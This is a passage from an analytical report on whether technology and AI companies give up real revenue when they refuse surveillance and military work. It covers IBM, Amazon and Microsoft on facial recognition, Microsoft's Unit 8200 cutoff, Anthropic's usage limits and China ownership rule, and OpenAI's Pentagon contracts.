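IBM acted first, announcing in a letter to Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software (IBM, 2020). *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) called this the boldest move yet by a big technology company against discriminatory uses of the technology. The decision cost IBM little. A person familiar with the business told CNBC at the time that it brought in no significant revenue, and the product already had a bad reputation. Researchers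 had measured an error rate of almost 35% on darker-skinned women, against less than 1% on lighter-skinned men, according to Consumer Reports. IBM also kept supporting its existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million (about $70 million) contract to build a biometric matching system for the UK Home Office. Police and immigration officers would use it to match fingerprints and, at a later stage, photographs of faces. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 letter ending its general-purpose facial recognition products, because the system checks suspects against a database and can't process video, so nobody could use it to identify faces in a crowd. The letter's wording allows this, since a system built for one government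 is not a general-purpose product. But the product IBM gave up had earned little, and the company later accepted this much larger contract for a closely related one.

Amazon, which had police customers, announced on 10 June a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition service. Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* described the moratorium as a reversal of the company's long-time defense of such use. An analyst at the advocacy group Access Now, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, credited the decision to years of pressure from campaigners and investors.

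The police customers paid very little, though. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the best known of them, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, paid about $7 a month for its searches. If 1,000 police forces had each paid ten times that, Amazon would have earned $840,000 a year, roughly the company's average revenue per minute in 2020.

Amazon hoped its one-year moratorium would give Congress enough time to pass rules, according to Michigan Public (2020). Congress was considering a police reform bill that would have limited federal officers' use of facial recognition, but did not pass it, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely. Under Amazon's service terms, the moratorium covers only police departments' use of face matching in criminal investigations, and they may still use it to look for missing people. The moratorium has lasted years longer than first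 planned, and the lost revenue would be very small for Amazon.

Microsoft followed on 11 June. Its president, Brad Smith, said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, 2020). Smith also said that Microsoft didn't supply the software to any US police department, so it lost no existing sales (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020). As worded, the promise doesn't cover federal agencies or police forces abroad.

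A lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California welcomed the moratorium but called on Microsoft to stop promoting legislation that would "legitimize and expand" police use of facial recognition. If that description is fair, Microsoft was giving up a market it had not yet entered while lobbying for legislation that would open that market on terms the company liked.

In April 2019, Microsoft president Brad Smith said the company had rejected a California law enforcement agency's request to put facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. The agency wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over and check it against a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that officers would wrongly hold women and minorities more often because the software's training pictures were mostly of white men, according to Claims Journal (2019). Microsoft had also declined a deal with a foreign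 country, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft has turned down California agency and foreign government contracts*.

Microsoft refused a California law enforcement agency's request for facial recognition to scan everyone its officers stopped, more than a year before the 2020 protests made such refusals popular. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, didn't name the agency or the price. He objected to the software's errors, but that objection weakens as the software improves. An objection to scanning everyone the police stop would get stronger, because accurate scans make surveillance more effective. Microsoft's 2020 condition for selling facial recognition to police, a law grounded in human rights, is closer to this second objection.

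### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won support for a customized, segregated area of Azure. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but with Azure it began storing the calls of millions of people, whether or not they were suspects. Intelligence sources said that officers had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza and arrests in the West Bank.

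The Israeli case for the archive starts with a wave of stabbings in 2015, many of them by teenagers unknown to the security services. An agency that records only the people it already suspects can't identify such attackers in advance. Several sources told +972 Magazine that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. But another intelligence officer described the archive as the place where colleagues "find the excuse" to arrest someone when they lack a good reason, and an archive of everyone's calls makes that possible for almost anybody.

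Microsoft's standard terms already prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, so it needed only evidence of a violation. In May 2025, after a review prompted by employees' concerns, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that the Israeli defense ministry had violated its terms. After the August articles, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The investigators worked from Microsoft's own business records and didn't open the customer's files, which Microsoft treats as private.

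On 25 September, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments. The Israeli military, by contrast, had told +972 Magazine that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data and never had done so.

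Microsoft still provides the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, including translation, according to *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the final account of its inquiry, published in June 2026. Its cybersecurity work for Israel also continued. The translation services are awkward because an Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate material gathered through mass surveillance. Microsoft may have cut off that use and kept harmless ones, but outsiders can't check. The EFF, a digital-rights group, credited Microsoft for acting but complained that it had not explained exactly which services it suspended.

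Microsoft's staff had been pressing the company for months, and the campaign group No Azure for Apartheid demanded that it end all ties with the Israeli military. In May 2025 an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference. In August police arrested 18 people at an encampment on Microsoft's campus, according to The Seattle Times (2026), and protesters then got into Smith's office.

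The 59 shareholders who filed a proposal in July 2025 for a report on Microsoft's human rights checks held just over $80 million of shares, according to *Risky Business*, the brief supporting the proposal. That was about 0.002% of the company. By the annual meeting in December, Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large funds on how to vote, had backed the proposal, GeekWire reported. Microsoft counted 26.34% of votes in favor. The vote came after the cutoff and can't have caused it, though executives already knew in September that the proposal was coming.

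### What the cutoff cost Microsoft

Microsoft estimated in internal documents from 2023 that its partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. If the total were $300 million, that would be $60 million a year, or about two hours of Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year.

Storing the calls can account for only a small part of such a sum. The Guardian's sources put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes, or 8 million gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, close to the list price of ordinary cloud storage, the bill would be $160,000 a month, or $1.9 million a year. A custom-built system would cost more than that, and one source told +972 Magazine that using Azure cost far more than buying servers. Still, most of the hundreds of millions would have had to come from computing, AI and engineering work, or from growth that hadn't happened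 yet. (The unit's leaders hoped to store ten times as much data within a few years.)

The timing reduces the figure further. The unit seems to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August articles, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced the cutoff, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner. Microsoft had therefore already lost some of the revenue. In September, it gave up the remaining services and the chance that the unit would come back once the publicity died down.

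Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions about the plan. If it went ahead, the refusal only moved the surveillance to another supplier.

Lawfare described Microsoft's September 2025 cutoff as a private company using a "kill switch" on a state surveillance program. A government at war has good reason to avoid a supplier that might do this, whatever it thinks of the rule involved. In the Nimbus contract, Amazon and Google had given up the option to cut off service, an assurance Microsoft can no longer offer. Microsoft had lost the tender and signed no comparable agreement, so it was free to enforce its terms.

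The wider loss could exceed what the unit itself paid. Defense computing units have moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, according to estimates in Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026, reportedly on a smaller scale. The Associated Press saw the terms of one $133 million contract between Microsoft and the ministry. If a contract of that size were renewed at half its value, Microsoft would lose about $66 million in revenue over the new term.

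The refusal did not cause all of this loss. Israeli government bodies had been moving to the Nimbus winners since 2021, and in 2026 the finance ministry decided to replace Microsoft's Office software with Google's, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026). Some of the defense work would probably have moved to the Nimbus winners even without the refusal.

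Microsoft lost sales but reduced a legal risk. The data had been stored in the European Union, and Israel's justice ministry had warned in 2022 that European human rights laws might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. The refusal did less to quiet Microsoft's critics. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that No Azure for Apartheid was protesting outside a company conference again in June 2026 because it wanted the whole relationship ended.

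After the cutoff in September, Microsoft kept investigating, sent a team to Israel in 2026, and parted with the head of its Israeli business and several other managers shortly before the contract renewal. It also promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts. These steps are better evidence than the cutoff that Microsoft cared about more than headlines, because a company concerned only with publicity could have stopped in September. However, part of the complaint was that local managers had not been open with headquarters, and most companies would punish that whatever they thought of surveillance.

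### Anthropic and US law enforcement

In September 2025, two senior Trump administration officials complained about Anthropic to the news outlet Semafor. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company had recently declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies because it would not make an exception to its usage policy for tasks including surveillance of US citizens. The policy limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could do with Claude, though they could still use it for other work.

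Other developers also restricted surveillance, but they tended to give more specific examples and often made exceptions for law enforcement. OpenAI prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implies that police may monitor people when they have legal authority. Anthropic barred domestic surveillance without defining the term for law enforcement, and seemed to read it broadly. If an FBI contractor wanted to use a model to sort through messages collected under a warrant, OpenAI's wording would apparently allow it, but Anthropic's might not.

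The officials objected that Anthropic was passing moral judgment on how agencies do their jobs, and worried that it was using vague terms to enforce its policy selectively, based on its politics. Their stronger argument is that courts and Congress should decide, since they already regulate domestic surveillance and answer to the public in a way that a software supplier doesn't. Contractors also need to know whether a supplier will allow a product before they build it. Albergotti contrasted Anthropic's policy with Microsoft's lack of say over whether an agency uses Excel to count weapons or pencils.

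Anthropic declined to comment, but it could have offered a reasonable defense. Legal limits on surveillance date from a time when people had to read the material, and that labor restrained agencies even where the law didn't. A model that can read millions of messages removes this restraint without any change in the law, and a rule that bars only unauthorized monitoring doesn't restore it. This supports a stricter rule, but it doesn't excuse leaving the rule's key term undefined. That vagueness gave the officials their best argument, though Albergotti reported no example from them of a favored customer.

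Nobody has published a figure for the business Anthropic refused. Direct sales to agencies brought in almost nothing because Anthropic had agreed to offer them its services for $1. Contractors used Claude through Amazon's government cloud and paid based on usage. Suppose Anthropic refused $50 million a year of contractor work. That figure is invented and probably too high, but it would have been only 1% of the company's run-rate revenue, which passed $5 billion in August 2025.

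Anthropic also had unusual bargaining power. The officials said that in some cases Claude was the only top-tier model cleared for top-secret work. Contractors who disliked the rule couldn't easily leave, so Anthropic could refuse the surveillance tasks and keep the rest of their business. For the same reason, its refusal may have prevented some surveillance for a while, whereas Unit 8200 could move to another cloud.

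The larger expected damage was political. Officials wanted loyalty from the AI companies they were promoting abroad, and the refusals deepened a hostility that had begun when Anthropic opposed a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. In October David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "fearmongering", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in a long post stressing how much the company agreed with the administration. That quarrel was mainly about regulation, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the surveillance rule. But Anthropic kept the rule even though it knew by the autumn of 2025 that doing so annoyed people who could hurt the company.

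### Small markets and existing liabilities

A skeptic could argue that developers give up surveillance sales mainly where the market is small or the product has already become a liability. The 2020 withdrawals fit this view well. IBM left a business that earned little and had embarrassed it, Amazon suspended sales worth almost nothing, and Microsoft promised to stay out of a market where it had no customers.

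Amazon's later conduct is the strongest support for the skeptic. It kept its moratorium on police face matching but also signed the $1.2 billion Nimbus contract. When the EFF wrote to ask how it was keeping its human rights promises, Amazon didn't acknowledge the letter. It fired an engineer who had urged colleagues to protest against Nimbus. A company that objected to government surveillance in general would have objected to Nimbus at least as much as to a sheriff's $7 subscription for face matching.

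Present sales may understate what a developer gives up. A police force that pays $7 a month for a trial might pay far more once every officer's camera runs the software. Axon, the largest US seller of police body cameras, came out against facial recognition in 2019, citing ethical concerns and accuracy, according to Government Technology's *Microsoft Joins Rising Chorus Against Facial Recognition*. Police were its core market, and it could have offered the feature to departments that already used its cameras. Although Axon still sold them cameras, and a wrongful arrest caused by its software would have damaged that business, the market it gave up was not small for the company.

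It is hard to tell whether a company dropped a product on principle or because it had become a liability, since products often become liabilities when the public starts objecting to the same harm a principled company would. Committed and uncommitted companies then drop the product at about the same time. A refusal made before a scandal is clearer evidence of commitment. IBM and Amazon acted during a national protest, and Microsoft acted against Unit 8200 only after newspapers had exposed the project, although its terms had always prohibited such use. Microsoft refused the California agency before there was much pressure to do so, but nobody has disclosed how much that sale was worth.

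Anthropic's refusals fit the skeptic's account least well. No newspaper had reported an agency misusing Claude, no staff revolt had forced the company to act, and the company got into political trouble for refusing the work rather than for doing it. The sales were probably small, as the skeptic would predict, but the customer was the government that regulates Anthropic, and a company that only wanted to appear principled could have refused a less dangerous one. In 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its bar on mass domestic surveillance, and Anthropic kept it.

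## OpenAI's removal of its ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy barred customers from using its models for "military and warfare". The company then deleted those words without announcing the change. A little over two years later, it agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, hours after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed over usage restrictions. Google was giving up a contract when it wrote its 2018 pledge, but no known lost sale is linked to OpenAI's ban.

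### What went and what stayed

The old policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new one told users not to harm themselves or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. It kept the restriction on weapons and explicitly mentioned their use, but no longer prohibited military work as such. The change apparently allowed an army to use ChatGPT to process procurement orders, which the old policy had prohibited.

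OpenAI changed the wording as part of a larger rewrite of its policies. In the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), it described the rewrite as making them "clearer" and more specific to each service, without mentioning the military. Two days after the change, a reporter compared the old and new versions in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change had mostly gone unnoticed until then, and expected the narrower rule to open up a lucrative defense market.

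OpenAI gave two explanations for the change. Its spokesman, Niko Felix, first said that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as not harming others. He later added by email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told Bloomberg that many people had thought the "blanket prohibition" ruled out projects they approved of (*OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools*, 2024). OpenAI was also in early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans.

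Makanju had a point, because a ban on all military use covers both protecting a hospital's network and planning an airstrike, and many people who oppose helping with airstrikes would want OpenAI to help protect the hospital. But OpenAI could have dealt with this by publicly adding an exception for cyber defense.

The critics whom The Intercept consulted worried about the other military uses that the deletion allowed. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers on risks including military use, said the new policy emphasized compliance with the law over safety, and much of warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, pointed out that OpenAI could now support the command systems around a weapon as long as it didn't help to develop the weapon itself. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute thought the remaining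 language was vague and the timing notable, given the use of AI targeting in Gaza. Felix responded to some of these concerns by saying the policy still barred "communications surveillance" as well as weapons and injury.

### What the ban had cost

There is no public record of OpenAI turning away a defense customer while the ban was in place. In April 2024 a spokeswoman said the company had sold no tools to the Department of Defense. The ban could explain that, but so could a lack of demand. In November 2023 the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, said most available AI wasn't mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. A year later, after OpenAI had removed the ban, Fortune (2024) still described much of the military's work with generative AI as small projects and tests.

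OpenAI's run-rate revenue was about $2 billion at the end of 2023, according to press estimates. If the ban had cost the company $10 million in sales that year, an invented figure that is probably too high, the loss would have equaled about half a percent of that revenue.

The ban also didn't keep the models away from the military. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, sells access to them through its Azure cloud, and it opened that service to the US government in 2023. The Pentagon experimented with it that year, according to unnamed sources in a Wired report summarized in Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) reported that Microsoft had also suggested a use for DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, at a Pentagon training seminar in October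 2023. It proposed using DALL-E to create pictures for training battle management systems, which commanders use to follow a battle and coordinate artillery fire and airstrikes. Microsoft said nobody had acted on the suggestion, and OpenAI said it had played no part in it.

Microsoft held that Pentagon customers who used OpenAI's models through Microsoft had to follow Microsoft's usage policies. But OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) claimed to apply to "all users of OpenAI’s models, tools, and services". The two positions seem incompatible for an Air Force officer using the models on Azure. If OpenAI received a share of these sales, it was earning money from a use that its own policy prohibited, and it gave up even less revenue.

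In August 2023, five months before OpenAI deleted the ban, DARPA (2023) named the company as one of four AI developers that would help contestants in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build software that finds and fixes security flaws. DARPA is a Pentagon agency, so OpenAI either thought the ban didn't cover this work or made an exception. The Intercept had asked that year whether OpenAI would enforce the ban against the Pentagon, and the company wouldn't say.

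### From cyber defense to the $200 million ceiling

OpenAI's first steps after deleting the ban were modest. In October 2024, OpenAI (2024) listed work it might do for national security agencies, including logistics, translation and studying how to reduce civilian harm, and said a formal internal process would review each use. By then, Microsoft and Palantir had already formed a partnership centered on OpenAI's GPT-4 to serve defense and intelligence agencies in classified settings, Fortune (2024) reported.

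In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, to improve systems that detect and respond to hostile drones. The companies did not disclose a price. OpenAI considered the work consistent with its weapons ban because the systems defend people against drones. That reading is reasonable for a radar operator's display, but less so for the interceptor the display helps to aim. The partnership also bears out the prediction Suchman made eleven months earlier.

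Meta made a similar change in November 2024. Its policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, prohibited military uses, but Meta made an exception for US agencies and contractors working on national security. Meta gave Llama away, so the prohibition had cost it almost no direct sales. It could also do little to enforce the rule against someone who already had a copy. Unlike OpenAI, Meta announced its exception and said whom it was for.

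In June 2025, OpenAI won its first large defense contract, a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for office work and "warfighting". The Pentagon legally committed just under $2 million at the outset (Breaking Defense, 2025). OpenAI's annualized revenue that month was $10 billion (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal*, 2025). At that rate, the contract's ceiling equaled about a week of revenue and the initial commitment less than two hours.

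The contract mattered more for access than for revenue. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The pages also cover the similar agreements that Google, Anthropic and xAI signed in July. All four companies could receive briefings on military operations and on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and forecast the risks of their own future models. A supplier that helps a customer decide what it needs is well placed to win later sales, so the work may have been worth more than $200 million.

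### The classified agreement of February 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. It accepted a clause allowing all lawful uses but supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians get, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. Google and xAI had also accepted the clause and had removed some of the restrictions built into their models. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's usual restrictions, so it could still refuse a soldier's request that the contract allowed.

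The Pentagon seems to have wanted that limit removed as well. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) published a contract document calling for special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". Another document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a contract with the same version number. OpenAI says that the published text was an early draft and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation within hours, and the Pentagon now says that the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI. Neither side has released the final text. If OpenAI's account is right, it refused a Pentagon demand that month without being penalized.

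OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the larger deal on the night of 27 February. He said that it covered classified networks and that the Pentagon had accepted OpenAI's safety principles, which Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) called similar to Anthropic's. Earlier that day or shortly before, OpenAI's leaders had discussed the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic at a staff meeting. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them blamed the breakdown on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had offended defense officials, partly through his blog posts.

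The next day, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI set out three red lines (the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War). OpenAI said that nobody would use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the contract language that it published starts by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", and then words the limits more narrowly than the red lines:

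| Subject | OpenAI's red line | Contract wording as first published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent directing of them "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" existing legal authorities |
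| Automated decisions | No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions that need human approval "under the same authorities" |

In each row, the contract forbids roughly what the law or the Pentagon's own policy already forbids. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. The published wording supports this for one Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date. It gives no date for the other rules it relies on, so any term that fixes those rules in their current form would have to be in the unpublished text.

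OpenAI's case relies mostly on technical enforcement. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need one running on the device itself. OpenAI also operates the "safety stack", which includes classifiers (programs that check for forbidden uses). Some of its engineers and safety researchers have security clearances to work on the deployment. This is a better argument than the contract wording because a classifier can block a request at once, whereas a company relying on a clause has to learn of the breach and then persuade the Pentagon or a court. OpenAI claimed that these arrangements gave its deal more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's.

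The cloud argument is incomplete, because a model in a data center can still choose targets for a drone while the drone stays connected. Outsiders can't check the other safeguards. The February contract documents contain a section on "System Oversight", but the Pentagon redacted all of it. The documents also allow OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. Engineers there might notice misuse, though their job under the contract is to help the military use the system.

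### The amendment, and whether the limits bind

The surveillance wording drew the most criticism, largely because of data that anyone can buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought Americans' location records, collected from phone apps, without warrants and with its lawyers' approval. A contract that bars only unlawful monitoring permits this. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, told a critic that the Pentagon had no legal authority to gather or analyze commercial data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) pointed out that a declassified report from the government's intelligence office described the Pentagon doing so.

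OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on new language within days, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that they had not yet formally signed it. Under the new text, the models "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also accepted that this covers deliberate tracking with purchased personal data. According to OpenAI, defense intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement before using its services. Fortune (2026) reported that Mulligan had already told a colleague that the contract excluded work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs most covert intelligence gathering.

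The amendment is a real gain because it appears to rule out something the Pentagon considers legal. It is also firmer than the clause Google accepted two months later, which says the models "should not" be used for mass surveillance. But the new text still opens with "consistent with applicable laws", and it prohibits only intentional surveillance. When an agency monitoring foreigners also collects Americans' messages, the government calls that collection incidental and considers it lawful. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the wording left the department room to do nearly anything and then say it hadn't meant to.

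Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would consider it surveillance if a model compiled dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases. He also didn't believe that the contract excluded the NSA. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.) Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said that only publishing the contract would settle such doubts. Mulligan said she wasn't obliged to share its language.

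The weapons clause has a similar problem. Altman described the principle as "human responsibility for the use of force", while Anthropic had asked for human oversight. The Decoder observed that responsibility can be assigned after a weapon fires, without requiring anyone to intervene beforehand.

OpenAI's stated remedy if the Pentagon breaks the agreement's limits is to end the contract. It would then have to give up a customer that had just threatened to shut a competitor out of defense work for insisting on limits, which could cost OpenAI far more than $200 million. Altman reportedly told staff that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology. OpenAI hasn't yet had to give up revenue to keep its red lines, so the agreement gives outsiders little evidence of whether it would.

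OpenAI's later documents point toward looser limits on weapons. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), announced in July 2026, sets out principles that also apply to the Pentagon contract. OpenAI described the February restrictions as consistent with these principles, but they do not rule out offensive operations or work on targeting, although targeting gets extra scrutiny. OpenAI rejects weapons that pick and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization", but says that a human need not approve every action. The February red line had no such qualification. OpenAI argues that accountable governments should make these decisions, and that companies should inform them. That argument is strongest where a legislature has set rules, and OpenAI says it supports legislation to establish safeguards around some of the highest-risk military uses.

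### What the backlash cost

US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from Friday to Saturday 28 February, the day after the deal, according to Sensor Tower data cited in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). The usual daily change was about 9%, according to Tech Digest, which also reported that downloads fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. An Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained some 10,000 followers, and Claude overtook ChatGPT as the top US app (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026).

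These figures are a poor measure of lost revenue because they are percentages of an unpublished number, most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription. The number of cancellations that would have offset the contract is easier to estimate. If the Pentagon spent the whole $200 million over two years, OpenAI would receive $100 million a year. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so losing about 417,000 subscribers would offset that. If the Pentagon spent only a tenth of the ceiling, about 42,000 would be enough. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so at least the smaller number is plausible, and the deal may have lost money in its first year.

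The staff reaction was smaller than Google's in 2018, when about a dozen people left over the much smaller Maven contract. Before the deal, more than 60 OpenAI employees had signed an open letter asking OpenAI and Google to refuse the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in early March, saying these questions had deserved more deliberation.

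Altman conceded that the deal had been "definitely rushed" and that its timing looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The backlash had some effect, because OpenAI announced the surveillance amendment three days after the first announcement, having shown no sign of planning one. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and said publicly that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. A company that cared only about taking a rival's business would have had little reason to do either, although both also brought OpenAI good publicity in a week when it badly needed it.

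### What the original ban was worth

OpenAI's ban was very weak evidence that it was committed to staying out of military work. In 2023, a company with no objection to such work could have published the same ban, because it would have given up very little revenue and could still have reached the Pentagon through Microsoft.

The ban could still have constrained OpenAI if repealing it had caused enough backlash. OpenAI reduced the backlash by making the change quietly, and nearly avoided it altogether. The deletion brought critical articles and a few questions at Davos. Users left in large numbers only two years later, when OpenAI had a contract they could object to and a competitor had just refused one. A published restriction apparently does little to constrain a company unless someone is checking the policy for changes, and even then the public may not react until the company makes a sale.

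OpenAI's silence doesn't prove bad faith, since its leaders may have sincerely concluded that the ban was too broad and wanted to avoid an argument. But if OpenAI had regarded the ban as a promise, it would have had a reason to explain why it was breaking it. It seems to have treated the ban as a default for a market it hadn't yet entered, which makes its other untested restrictions weaker evidence that it would forgo revenue.

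OpenAI is at least more candid in its current policy. The version in force since 20 November 2026 still prohibits developing, buying or using weapons, and bars any national security work "without our review and approval". OpenAI can grant chosen partners exceptions to some of its rules. Ordinary customers therefore face a stricter policy than in January 2024, while the Pentagon, which has the most to spend on such work, negotiates its own terms.

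## Anthropic's cutoff of Chinese-controlled companies

On 5 September 2025, Anthropic decided to stop serving companies under majority Chinese ownership. One of its executives estimated the lost revenue at "low hundreds of millions of dollars", far more than Google gave up by leaving Maven. OpenAI gave no such estimate for its military ban. Anthropic had business as well as political reasons for the cutoff, because some Chinese companies build models that compete with Claude, and Anthropic has accused several of training theirs on Claude's answers.

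### Ownership instead of location

Anthropic already refused to sell to companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Some of them got around the ban through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, as Anthropic acknowledged in a statement quoted in RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. Singapore was a favorite location for these subsidiaries, according to Financial Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*.

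The new rule closed this gap by barring any organization that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region, wherever the organization operates. Suppose a Beijing company owns a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Amsterdam. The Amsterdam firm can't use Claude, even if all its staff and customers are European. It could use Claude if the holding company reduced its stake to 50%.

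OpenAI had taken a different approach in July 2024, when it blocked traffic from China to its API, the channel through which other companies' software uses its models. That block depended on where a request came from. Four invented customers show how the two approaches differ:

| Customer | OpenAI's 2024 block | Anthropic's rules from September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Chinese company in Beijing | Refused | Refused |
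| Its wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore | Served | Refused |
| A German carmaker's office in Shanghai | Refused | Refused |
| A Singapore startup with a 40% Chinese shareholder | Served | Served |

Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic the first US AI company to limit sales to China, but OpenAI had already blocked access there. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* more precisely calls Anthropic the first to cut off customers because of their ownership.

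The rule took effect immediately, and the Financial Times named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies it could affect. It also covers customers who use Claude through a cloud provider. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's stock-market filing. The cloud provider deals directly with these customers and may know much more about them than Anthropic does. At the time, Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic hadn't said how it would enforce the rule with companies that resell its models.

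### Two estimates, both from Anthropic

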